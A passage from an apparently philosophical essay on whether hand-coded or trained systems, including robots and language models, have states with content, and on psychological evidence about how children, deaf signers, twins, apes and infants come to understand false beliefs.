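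Shea makes the same argument about two monkeys created by lightning. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to their right. He claims that when the monkeys are created, there is no substantial sense in which the first is getting it right and the second wrong. That soon changes, because reaching for the grapes gets the first monkey fed.

A critic will say that the second monkey is plainly missing the grape, but Shea can answer that this assumes the monkey was trying to get it. The scrapyard robot seems to be in a similar position. It didn't get the sound "basket" from English speakers, though we naturally think it was right when it makes that sound and Sally walks to the basket. A storm could as easily have produced a robot that made the sound "box" in the same circumstances, and we would call that robot wrong only because we had interpreted its noises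 as English.

Swampman would start to learn as soon as he left the swamp, but the scrapyard robot might not. It matches the trained robot piece for piece, so if engineers froze the trained robot's weights, the scrapyard robot can't learn either. Shea's third condition also requires an organism, and the robot isn't one. It could answer questions about Sally for years without any of its states acquiring content. But Shea isn't entirely strict about organisms. In his example of the recharging device, he treats persistence as a source of function for a machine. A scrapyard robot that was given electricity for helping Sally find things might therefore qualify.

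### The same weights, written and learned

The contrast between writing and learning assumes that we can tell which one produced a capacity, but computing often mixes the two. People write the training procedure and decide what counts as a mistake, and they can also write the finished weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The compiler was meant for testing methods of interpreting networks on models whose workings were already understood. The researchers expected never to compile a full language model this way, but they suggested replacing parts of a trained model with compiled parts. The resulting network would be partly hand-coded and partly trained.

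A very small network can show how little you can learn about the origin of finished weights by inspecting them. Suppose a robot uses a single artificial neuron to determine when to update its record of where Sally thinks the marble is. The neuron has two inputs. The first is 1 if the marble has moved, and the second is 1 if Sally is watching; otherwise each is 0. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If the total is more than 2, it fires and the robot updates the record.

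An engineer can set the weights by hand. She wants the neuron to fire only when both inputs are 1, so she types in 2 for movement and 1 for watching. When Sally sees the marble move, the total is 3 and the neuron fires. When it moves behind her back, the total is 2 and the neuron doesn't fire. If the marble stays put, the total is at most 1.

Another engineer has the robot learn, starting from weights of 3 and 0. At first the robot updates Sally's record whenever the marble moves, whether or not she is watching. The engineer shows it some scenes and tells it after each one whether the neuron should have fired. If the neuron fired when it shouldn't have, the training rule subtracts 1 from the weight of every input that was on. If the neuron didn't fire when it should have, the rule adds 1 instead.

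| What happens to the marble | Weights before | Total | Did the neuron fire? | Should it have? | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It moves while Sally is out | 3 and 0 | 3 | Yes | No | 2 and 0 |
| It moves while Sally watches | 2 and 0 | 2 | No | Yes | 3 and 1 |
| It moves while Sally is out | 3 and 1 | 3 | Yes | No | 2 and 1 |
| It moves while Sally watches | 2 and 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 and 1 |
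| It moves while Sally is out | 2 and 1 | 2 | No | No | 2 and 1 |

Both neurons now have weights of 2 and 1, so nobody could tell from the numbers which engineer produced which. On Shea's account, the second neuron's weights get their function from feedback, while the first neuron's get theirs only from design.

Now suppose the first engineer runs the same five scenes as a check. Her neuron makes no mistakes, so the training rule never changes its weights. If going through training gives the neuron a function of its own, then the hand-coded neuron can gain underived content without changing internally. If going through training isn't enough, then feedback has to alter a system to give it a function. That would be awkward for a theory modelled on evolution, because selection also preserves existing traits by weeding out worse variants. A historical theorist could say that the check counts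 because the rule would have changed the weights if they had been wrong, but that would leave very little difference between careful engineering and learning.

It's also debatable whether training is a kind of selection. In natural selection, many individuals differ and some leave more offspring, whereas the training rule adjusted a single pair of weights. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, which is a problem for theories that derive all content from selection. Shea avoids this problem by listing learning from feedback as a separate source of function.

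### What training does for a language model

Language models are a harder test, because many of them have learned only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether such a model's internal states can be about things like dogs and uranium, or only about patterns of words. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world, both drawn from function-based theories. The state must have the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

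They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it, and a model trained on the text picks up some of that information. The connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it because they have heard of it from others.

The second condition is harder to meet, because in its initial training a model only has to predict the next word, and its success depends on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the first. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on the facts about uranium,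 so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this stage gives the model the function of producing true statements, and that when it produces a false one, it misrepresents the world.

They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that training satisfies the selection condition. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers trained separate classifiers to tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the classifiers had an error rate of only 1.7%. If training kept the weights that track the board because tracking it helped the network predict legal moves, then some of the network's states may have the function of representing the board.

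Neither argument is meant to show that a language model has beliefs. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how language models differ from simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a steady speed, which engineers also tune so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction would let them accept that a speed controller has a state about speed and still deny that it thinks.

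Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that function-based theories stop being convincing when philosophers apply them to language models. The theories became credible by explaining animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks of its performance. A language model succeeds or fails according to whether its words satisfy people, so in Cojocariu's view its history of selection gets its connection to the world from the human raters.

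Coelho Mollo and Millière had already answered a similar worry in 2023. They accept that a model's states depend on people for their meaning but, like Horst, distinguish this from having meaning only because people interpret them. In the blog post, they concede that a model's *complete* dependence on people differs substantially from the biological case. They also point to newer robot models trained on images, bodily states and actions together. This training keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. That answers the complaint about raters, at least for robots that learn from what their actions achieve. This answer wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu, who thinks that only an organism's experience of a world it cares about can connect its words to things.

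Even if the meaning of the model's states doesn't depend on interpretation, the raters cause another difficulty, because they reward the answers they *think* are true. When they are right, a state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks the raters' opinions will earn the same rewards. If most of them wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". One could say that the model's function is to state the truth and that its training went wrong in this case, or that its function is to match what the raters believe. On the second reading, training would have given it states about other people's beliefs without anyone intending to.

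## Is human theory of mind built in or learned?

On Dretske's theory, the hand-coded robot has no beliefs about Sally because it never learned to act on its records. Unlearned theory of mind in people would be a problem for this theory. When a four-year-old says that Sally will look in the basket, hardly anyone doubts that the child has a real belief about what Sally thinks. If an innate mechanism lets the child form such beliefs, then an unlearned capacity can produce genuine beliefs, and a robot's lack of learning doesn't by itself show that it has none. Psychologists have argued for about forty years over whether there is such a mechanism.

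### What "innate" can mean

Using an idea from the biologist C. H. Waddington, the philosopher André Ariew argues that a trait is innate to the extent that it develops in the same way across a wide range of environments. Having five fingers on each hand is innate in this sense, because children grow them wherever they are raised, but speaking Portuguese is not. One problem with this definition is that it counts some learned beliefs as innate, such as the belief that water is wet, which children learn everywhere.

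Richard Samuels, another philosopher, proposes that a psychological trait is innate if no psychological process, such as learning or reasoning, explains how the person acquired it. This gives the right answer about water, but it is too broad. If someone swallowed a pill that rearranged her brain so that she could speak Latin, no psychological process would explain her Latin, but it wouldn't be innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must arise in the normal course of development.

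The two definitions can classify theory of mind differently. If all children work out what beliefs are by watching people make mistakes, the capacity will appear in almost every environment, so it will be innate on Ariew's definition but learned on Samuels's. Dretske's requirement is about learning, so Samuels's definition is more useful here. The hand-coded robot's capacity, like the Latin from the pill, is certainly unlearned, though "innate" may be the wrong word for it.

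Paul Griffiths objects that people use the word "innate" without distinguishing three kinds of trait: those that are hard to change, those that are typical of a species, and those that evolution designed. A trait can be of one kind without being of the others. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect predators, so the helmet is an evolved defence, but whether it appears depends on the environment. Similarly, evidence that nearly all children understand false beliefs by a certain age shows that this understanding is typical of humans, but it doesn't follow that experience has no effect on it.

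### Three accounts of how children come to understand belief

Alan Leslie thinks the innate mechanism first appears in pretend play. When a mother holds a banana to her own ear, her two-year-old can understand that she is pretending it is a telephone, without becoming confused about what bananas are. To do this, the child has to keep "it is a telephone" separate from her own beliefs about the world and attribute it to her mother. Leslie argues that children later use the same kind of representation to understand what other people believe.

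To explain why three-year-olds fail the Sally–Anne task, Leslie proposes that a second process chooses between possible contents for Sally's belief, and that it favours the true one because people's beliefs are usually true. The child must therefore suppress "box" to answer "basket". A three-year-old has the concept of belief but can't yet do this reliably. On his account, experience helps to trigger the mechanism and supplies information about what Sally did, but it doesn't teach the child what a belief is.

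Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children revise their understanding of minds much as scientists revise theories. A two-year-old explains what people do by what they want and see, so she expects someone who wants a marble to go where the marble is. When people sometimes go to the wrong place, she at first ignores these cases or explains them away. As the cases accumulate, she adopts the new theory that people act on representations of the world that may be wrong.

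Probability theory can describe this kind of revision. Suppose a child begins with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the theory without beliefs, because it is simpler. She then sees a man look for biscuits in a tin that she knows is empty and he doesn't. Say the belief theory gave this a probability of 0.8, and the simpler theory only 0.1, since on that theory people go to the wrong place only by accident. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

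50 × (0.1 / 0.8) = 6.25

A second mistake of the same kind brings the odds down to about 0.8 to 1, so the belief theory is now slightly ahead. But watching people find biscuits in a full tin doesn't change the odds at all if both theories predict it equally well. That could explain why a child can watch people for years before she changes her mind. (Real children presumably need far more than two examples.)

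Cecilia Heyes, who developed her account partly with Chris Frith, compares mindreading to reading print. Thoughts, like the meanings of words, can't be seen, so children have to learn which visible signs go with which mental states. Adults teach them this in conversation, for instance by saying "Grandma's frowning because she thinks we forgot her birthday". In Heyes's view, genes give children an interest in faces and voices, as well as a powerful general ability to learn, but no concept of belief.

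Reading is a useful comparison because people invented writing only about five thousand years ago, too recently for evolution to have produced a module for it. Yet practised readers have a brain region that specialises in written words, and dyslexia runs in families. Specialised brain regions and the difficulties of autistic people therefore don't prove that theory of mind has an innate module, though defenders of modules have often cited them as evidence.

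### When children pass

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 591 experimental conditions from 77 articles. Its main analysis used the 362 conditions that best showed how children of a given age judge someone else's false belief. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They did worse than chance until about 41 months, because they consistently pointed to where the object really was instead of guessing. At 44 months they were right half the time. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, so at 56 months they were right about 75% of the time.

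If young children understand beliefs and only find the test confusing, a simpler test should help them most. Wellman and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the character was a doll or a real person, or whether the question was about what he would do or what he thought. Other changes helped, such as telling the child that someone had moved the object to play a trick. But they helped children of all ages about equally, so younger children still did much worse than older ones. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children acquire a new concept during these years.

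Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the analysis was methodologically useful but brought no theoretical progress on the mechanisms involved. They have a point, because both sides expect improvement with age. Boys' voices break at a fairly predictable age without any learning. The process that suppresses "box" could also get steadily stronger without learning, until most children can manage it.

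Some evidence supports that suggestion. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate association between understanding false beliefs and executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a tempting response. Leslie would predict this association, but so would someone who thinks children need self-control to acquire the concept, for example because they must set aside what they know to notice what someone else thinks.

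Wellman and colleagues also compared children's answers about other people with their answers about themselves. In one common test, a child says that a crayon box contains crayons, opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was inside before opening it. Young children got this wrong as often as they did questions about someone else's false belief. So their difficulty extends beyond keeping track of other people, and they may not yet have the concept of a false belief, although Leslie could say that "sweets" is as hard for them to suppress as "box".

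The odds of a correct answer also varied by country. They were 2.27 times as high in Australia as in the United States, and 1.48 times as high in the United States as in Japan. At an age when American children answer correctly half the time, these odds imply that Australian children would do so about 69% of the time and Japanese children about 40%. Upbringing may explain these differences, but we can't tell from these figures which part of it matters, and translating the questions may also have affected the answers.

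### Looking times and failed replications

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tested 56 infants without asking them anything. If their finding was correct, it gave the case for an innate mechanism what Leslie (2005), in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, called "dramatic new support".

1. An infant watches a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. On two more occasions, the woman reaches into the green box as if to get it.
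2. The toy moves to a yellow box. For some infants, the woman watches this through an opening in the wall. For others, the opening is shut, so she should still believe that the toy is in the green box.
3. The woman reaches into one of the boxes and stops, and the experimenters time how long the infant looks. Infants generally look longer at things they didn't expect.

Infants looked longer when the woman's reach didn't match where she should have believed the toy was, whether that belief was true or false. In another condition, the woman saw the toy go into the yellow box but didn't see it return to the green one. Infants then expected her to reach into the yellow box, although the toy wasn't there and she had never reached into that box before. So they weren't just expecting her to go to the toy or repeat an earlier reach.

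Onishi and Baillargeon considered whether the infants might have learned a rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. They preferred to say that the infants attributed beliefs, for two reasons. First, in other experiments, infants predicted where someone would search even though she had to infer where the object was. Second, they appealed to the theory that children have an abstract system for interpreting behaviour from birth. But if that theory is a reason for thinking that the infants attributed beliefs, the infants' performance can't also be independent evidence for the theory.

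Even if the infants did attribute beliefs, they could have learned to, since a fifteen-month-old has spent more than a year watching people look for things. An early ability leaves less time for learning and is unlikely to have come from conversation, but its earliness doesn't rule out learning.

Researchers have also had trouble repeating some of the best-known results with toddlers. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, used an eye tracker to record where 25-month-olds looked just before an actor reached for a ball. Most looked towards the place where she falsely believed it was, but the study had only 20 children in two conditions. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not find the effect in 48 children aged two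 to three, or in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months.

Two of the original researchers then took part in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, which tested 160 children and also failed to replicate the original result. Only about half the children looked towards the right place even when they didn't have to take a false belief into account. This suggests that the test doesn't reliably get two-year-olds to anticipate what people will do, in which case it can't show whether they understand beliefs.

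ManyBabies, a worldwide collaboration of infant laboratories, developed a new version and began with the easier question of whether children distinguish people who know something from people who don't. It reported the results in Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, whose authors include Baillargeon. In the main study, the eye movements of 703 adults clearly differed depending on whether the person on the screen knew or didn't know. The eye movements of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated people's actions from their goals. The study didn't test false beliefs, and the researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or just didn't show it.

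These failures concern where children look in advance, which isn't what Onishi and Baillargeon measured. Newer evidence also suggests that toddlers do take false beliefs into account. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched two characters open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. If both characters had seen the toys change places, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy in it. If neither had seen the switch, they preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be, as though they gave that character credit for trying to help. So it would be a mistake to conclude that two-year-olds can't take false beliefs into account, but the evidence that they can is much less secure than it looked in 2007.

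### Growing up with little language

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't know a sign language, so the children can go years with very little language. Deaf children whose parents sign have a full language from birth. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effects of deafness from those of language. The children with signing parents generally pass false-belief tasks at about the usual age, while children who learn to sign late often pass years later.

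The late signers might simply have trouble following the instructions. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* addressed this with tasks that used as few words as possible. Deaf children with delayed language were still late to pass. Their scores were related to their vocabulary and to how well they understood sentences like "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". Such a sentence can be true even if the part after "that" is false, so learning to use one may give a child a way to represent a false belief.

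Not every study finds that early signing matters. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes one in which the age at which deaf young adults had learned to sign did not predict their scores on more advanced tests. But the tests were probably in written form, which might have put some participants at a disadvantage, and the analysis included people who had answered the control questions wrongly.

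Deaf children in Nicaragua had no common language until new schools brought them together in the 1970s and they began to create one. The first pupils' version was rudimentary, but younger children who joined later developed it and added more signs for thinking and knowing. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested adults and adolescents who used the language and followed them for two years. According to Scientific American, the test was a series of pictures in which one boy moves a toy from under a bed while another is out of the room. Participants chose between two final pictures, in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place.

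The adults who had grown up with the rudimentary version used few signs for mental states and generally failed, despite decades of experience with other people. Over the two years, some of them learned more language, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

Homesigners have even less language, only the gestures they invented to communicate with their families. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports that watching people interact had not been enough for deaf adult homesigners to develop an understanding of false beliefs. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that adult homesigners could work out what another person sees. They also did well on representational change tasks, which usually ask people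 about their own earlier false beliefs, but they had difficulty with other people's false beliefs.

Heyes's account explains these results best, because the homesigners and the older Nicaraguan signers lacked conversation. The results are harder to explain with a version of Gopnik and Wellman's account in which children learn mainly by watching, because these adults had seen people make plenty of mistakes. But Gopnik and Wellman can say that people's mistakes are hard to interpret until someone talks about them.

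Leslie can reply that innate systems also need suitable input. A kitten that spends its first few months with one eye closed may never see properly with that eye, but this doesn't mean that kittens learn to see from their mothers. The comparison fits the Nicaraguan adults less well, because they improved in adulthood, once they had more language. Language might have triggered an existing mechanism, but that is hard to distinguish from learning. The adults may also have understood more about minds than the pictures revealed. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* warns against treating failure on these tasks as a lack of theory of mind.

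### What twins can show

Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are probably the reason. Hughes and Cutting (1999), in *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind*, tested 119 pairs of three-year-olds and found a correlation of 0.66 between the scores of identical twins and 0.32 between those of fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between children that genetic differences account for:

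2 × (0.66 − 0.32) = 0.68

Their own, more careful calculation gave 67%.

In 2005, Claire Hughes and colleagues tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins and got a very different answer. *Genetic contribution to ‘theory of mind’ in adolescence* (Warrier and Baron-Cohen, 2018) reports that the twins' shared environment seemed to contribute more than their genes to the differences in scores. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* puts the heritability in that study at only 15%. *Individual differences in theory of mind ability in middle childhood* (Ronald, Viding and colleagues, 2007) also found that the differences were largely environmental, in more than 600 pairs of nine-year-olds. The two larger studies deserve more weight, but the children were older and took different tests, so genes might really matter more at three.

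In *Individual Differences in Theory of Mind from Preschool to Adolescence*, Hughes and Devine list four kinds of evidence for environmental influence, including twin studies and training studies. Preschoolers get better at reasoning about mental states when adults expose them to more talk about those states, and group discussions had a lasting effect on Italian nine-year-olds. Training studies are more direct evidence of learning than twin correlations because the researchers changed the children's experience themselves.

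Twin studies can't show whether the capacity for theory of mind is innate, because they explain only the differences between people. For example, the environment explains most of the variation in how many legs people have, since most people with fewer than two lost a leg through an accident or illness, but this doesn't mean that children learn to have two legs. Genes can also affect how well people do something they all have to learn, such as reading.

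### One system or two?

If infants can keep track of what people believe, it is puzzling that three-year-olds consistently fail the Sally–Anne task. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggested in 2009 that humans have two systems, an early one that is fast but inflexible and a later one that is slower and more demanding but lets people reason about beliefs in general. They compared this to how people handle number, since infants can tell roughly which of two groups of dots is larger but need years of teaching before they can do long division.

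Apperly and Butterfill think the early system records what they call "registrations". A registration links a person, an object and the place where she last encountered it. This is enough to predict that Sally will go to the basket, but it leaves out how she thinks of the object. Suppose Sally sees a masked man hide in the cellar and doesn't realise that he is her brother. The early system links Sally, her brother and the cellar, so if she wants to find her brother, it predicts that she will go to the cellar. To predict that she'll look for him somewhere else, you have to understand that she thinks of the man in the cellar only as a masked man.

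Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) don't accept this division, and include false beliefs among the mental states that infants can reason about. The failed replications are a problem for both sides, because an early system has less to explain if infants don't track beliefs. Schuwerk and colleagues (2018) noted that the findings they couldn't replicate were "central pillars" of accounts that distinguish implicit from explicit theory of mind.

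The proposal also complicates the comparison with the hand-coded robot, whose entry "Sally: marble in basket" is very close to a registration because it links a person, an object and a place. The robot would make the same mistake about Sally's brother. If Apperly and Butterfill are right, the part of the human capacity most likely to be innate doesn't represent beliefs as such, and the ability that clearly involves representing them comes later and may be learned.

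### Does an unlearned capacity count?

Leslie, Gopnik, Wellman and Heyes disagree about how much children learn, but none of them suggests that an innate ability to understand beliefs would be less real than a learned one. Leslie thinks the concept of belief is innate and that a child who uses it is thinking about what Sally really believes. Gopnik and Wellman allow that infants start with some understanding of people, which they later revise. Heyes rejects an innate module because of the evidence about development, not because its products would be fake. This doesn't refute Dretske, since they weren't trying to say what makes something a belief. But if Leslie is right, Dretske's requirement would commit him to a surprising view of children.

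A defender of the requirement could deny that Leslie is right. Experience clearly affects when people come to understand false beliefs, and the Nicaraguan study suggests that without enough language they may never do so. Nobody has shown that any part of the mature capacity develops without learning. But this defence depends on what psychologists discover. If they established that the concept of belief develops without learning, as teeth do, most of us would still say that four-year-olds have beliefs about what Sally thinks, and would conclude that their ability to understand what she thinks is innate.

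A better reply, already open to Dretske, is that the child has at least learned to use the mechanism's output. Nativists can accept this, since Onishi and Baillargeon write that development mainly involves "learning which states underlie which actions". But the reply fails if a child can use the mechanism correctly the first time, before she has had a chance to learn what follows from its output. The defender could explain that first use by natural selection, but this would give up the requirement that the individual has to learn.

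The defender could also apply the requirement to the whole creature instead of to each of its capacities. A child learns constantly, and any information about Sally that an innate mechanism gives her joins many beliefs she acquired through experience. She may have learned that Sally hates losing things and that the basket is hard to open. The hand-coded robot has no learned beliefs for its records to join. This difference may be a good reason to treat the child's unlearned states as beliefs but not the robot's.

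But on this version of the requirement, nobody has to train the robot to track what people think. Engineers could let it learn other things, such as which drawers stick and which toys people ask for most often, and use what it learned when it decides how to help, while leaving the rule for updating Sally's record as they wrote it. Much like the child in Leslie's account, the robot would then have an unlearned way of working out what Sally thinks and a lot of learned information to use with it.

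## How can one tell a belief about a mind from a rule about behaviour?

The hand-coded robot's entry "Sally: marble in basket" might represent what Sally thinks, or it might only be a step in applying a rule about what people do. The robot answers "basket" either way. Psychologists face the same difficulty with apes and infants, because neither can explain their predictions.

Two observers could reach the right answer in the Sally–Anne task like this:

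| | Observer who attributes a belief | Observer who uses a behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|
| What she notices | Sally saw the marble go into the basket and was out when it moved | The same |
| What she concludes about Sally's mind | Sally believes the marble is in the basket | Nothing |
| The principle she applies | People look for a thing where they believe it is | People look for a thing where they last saw it |
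| What she predicts | Sally will look in the basket | Sally will look in the basket |

"Saw" is a word for a mental state, but the rule can be stated more strictly without it, as "people look for a thing where it was when they last faced it with their eyes open."

The same replacement is possible for other predictions. The first observer works out the belief from what she has observed, b = f(o), and then the action from the belief, a = g(b). A single rule that goes straight from observation to action, h(o) = g(f(o)), gives the same prediction every time. So a correct prediction doesn't by itself show that an observer worked out the belief.

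Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, raised this problem for research on apes. They accept that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee that sees another's hair bristle recognises a threat display and expects a charge. It might also think that the other animal is angry, but it could infer this only by first recognising the display. Since recognising the display is enough to predict the charge, Povinelli and Vonk see nothing to gain by also crediting the chimpanzee with a thought about anger.

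Povinelli and Vonk discuss an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room containing two cups. If only the low-ranking animal had watched someone put food in a cup, it often went for the food. If the dominant had watched too, it was less likely to. In a control condition, one dominant watched the food being hidden, but a different dominant was there when the door opened. A low-ranking animal that is bolder with the second dominant may seem to understand that she doesn't know where the food is. But it could simply be following the rule that animals go after food if they were there and facing it when it was hidden, which the second dominant wasn't. Povinelli and Vonk expected further controls to fail in the same way: "Control will chase control with no end in sight." Danón (2016) notes that this difficulty has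 become known as the "logical problem".

The argument shows that these experiments don't favour attribution over a rule, but chimpanzees may still attribute mental states. It also applies to people. Povinelli and Vonk suggest that humans inherited the same system for categorising behaviour and added a second one that interprets behaviour in terms of mental states. They think we may still rely mostly on the older system in dealing with one another, and Andrews (2005) takes them to hold that humans, too, predict behaviour without reasoning about beliefs and desires. If so, an adult who expects Sally to go to the basket may be using the rule, even though the adult could say what Sally believes.

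### Heyes's goggles

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a way around the problem. On her definition, an animal with a theory of mind treats mental states as separate from the evidence for them. Suppose a chimpanzee, Al, judges that another, Bert, can see a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he bases this judgement on the daylight, Bert's open eyes and the clear line between Bert and the predator, but he treats Bert's seeing the predator as a further fact that explains why Bert runs away. Heyes wanted a situation in which Al could not tell from observing Bert whether Bert could see, and would have to work it out from his own experience.

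1. Each chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair is opaque and the other is see-through, but from a distance only the rims look different. For half the animals the red pair is opaque, and for the other half the blue pair is.
2. The chimpanzee then learns a game. One trainer stays in the room while someone hides food in one of four containers, and another trainer goes out. Both trainers then point to a container, and the chimpanzee gets the food if it follows the one who stayed.
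3. On occasional test trials, both trainers stay, but one wears red goggles and the other blue while the food is being hidden. Both point as before. The experimenters reward all choices on these trials or none, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer from the rewards.

A chimpanzee wears two pairs of goggles with different coloured rims and can see through only one of them. If it understands seeing, it should later follow the trainer who wears that pair. It can't have inherited a rule for this, because the colours are arbitrary and an inborn trust in red rims would mislead half the animals. Nor can it have learned a rule by watching others, because it has never seen anyone else in goggles. It can work out which trainer can see only from its own experience of wearing them.

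Povinelli and Vonk support this kind of test and describe a version with buckets. They stress that letting animals try something for themselves isn't enough. Povinelli had earlier let chimpanzees play with buckets and then beg for food from either a person with a bucket over her head or a person holding one on her shoulder. The chimpanzees showed no preference. Even if they had begged from the person who could see them, it would have proved little, because they'd already had plenty of chances to learn how others behave with their faces covered.

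### Infants in blindfolds and apes behind a screen

In 2011, the psychologist Atsushi Senju and colleagues tried a version of the test on 36 infants of about 18 months. Half the infants spent five minutes with an opaque blindfold, and the other half with one that looked identical but was see-through. They all then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy in a box while a woman looked on. The woman put on what looked like the blindfold the infants had been given, and the puppet took the toy out and left with it. After she uncovered her eyes, an eye tracker recorded where each infant looked just before she would normally have reached for the toy.

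Of the 18 infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first towards the box where the toy had been, as though they expected the woman to search there. Only 6 of the 18 who had worn the see-through blindfold looked there first. If the infants in this second group assumed the woman had watched the toy go, they had no reason to expect her to reach for either box. A rule about what the woman did on the screen can't explain the difference, because both groups watched her do the same things.

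Senju and colleagues admitted that the infants may only have worked out whether the woman could see, without attributing a belief to her. Heyes raised other doubts in 2014, which Kano, Krupenye and colleagues summarise in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action in a false-belief test*. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold might have found it more distracting in the video, and so missed the puppet taking the toy away. They would then have looked at the box because they themselves thought the toy was in it. Infants might also have recognised the cloth from home, or noticed differences in how the experimenter handled the two kinds of blindfold. The video was also similar to the one Southgate, Senju and Csibra had used in 2007, whose result other laboratories have had trouble repeating.

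Kano and colleagues designed an experiment, published in 2019, to meet Heyes's objections. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. An experimenter wheeled a screen of white cloth up to each ape and held food and other objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for some apes and see-through from close up for the rest, but the two screens looked the same from a distance. The cloth was unlike any the apes usually saw, and the experimenter made the same movements with both screens.

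The apes later watched a video of a man in a dispute with a character in an ape costume. The character hid an object in one of two boxes while the man watched. The man then scuttled behind the screen, and the character moved the object to the other box before taking it away. When the man came back, he reached out between the boxes for six seconds, and Kano and colleagues measured how long the ape looked at each. They calculated a score:

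(time on the first box − time on the second box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. An ape with no preference would score 0.

Apes that had experienced the screen as opaque scored reliably above 0, which suggests they expected the man to search where he had last seen the object. Apes that had seen through the screen did not, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Both groups had paid equal attention to the object being moved, so distraction doesn't explain the result.

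The evidence is still modest. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box while the man was reaching. Kano and colleagues also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and the groups did not differ on that measure. If two measures are independent and the threshold for significance is p < 0.05, the chance that at least one will reach significance by luck is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

Results from other versions of the test are mixed. Kano and colleagues report that chimpanzees had failed to beg more from a person in a see-through mask than from one in an opaque mask. But when competing for food, chimpanzees were more inclined to steal it from behind an opaque screen than from behind an identical-looking one that they had seen through. Dogs failed a test of this kind, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. A failure is hard to interpret because an animal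 might know that others can see but not think to apply what it has learned about a screen to them.

An ape could also pass the test by using a behaviour rule. It might learn that the screen blocks the line between a pair of eyes and an object, as a wall does, and then apply an old rule about how others act when a wall is in the way. Kano and colleagues accept that they haven't excluded this. But this explanation requires more than a simple behaviour rule. The ape presumably discovers that the screen blocks the line by finding that it can't see the food, and it must then assume that the screen will do the same to the man. An animal could not learn this only by watching others. It is much harder to settle by experiment whether this assumption already counts as a thought about the man's seeing.

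### Jays that had been thieves

In a 2001 study of scrub jays, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton also varied what their subjects had experienced. Scrub jays hide food and steal what other birds have hidden. Emery and Clayton compared three groups of seven birds. The first had watched other jays hide food and had then stolen it, the second had watched but never stolen, and the third had stolen without having watched. Each jay hid worms in a tray, sometimes in private and sometimes while another jay watched from the next cage. Three hours later, it got the tray back in private.

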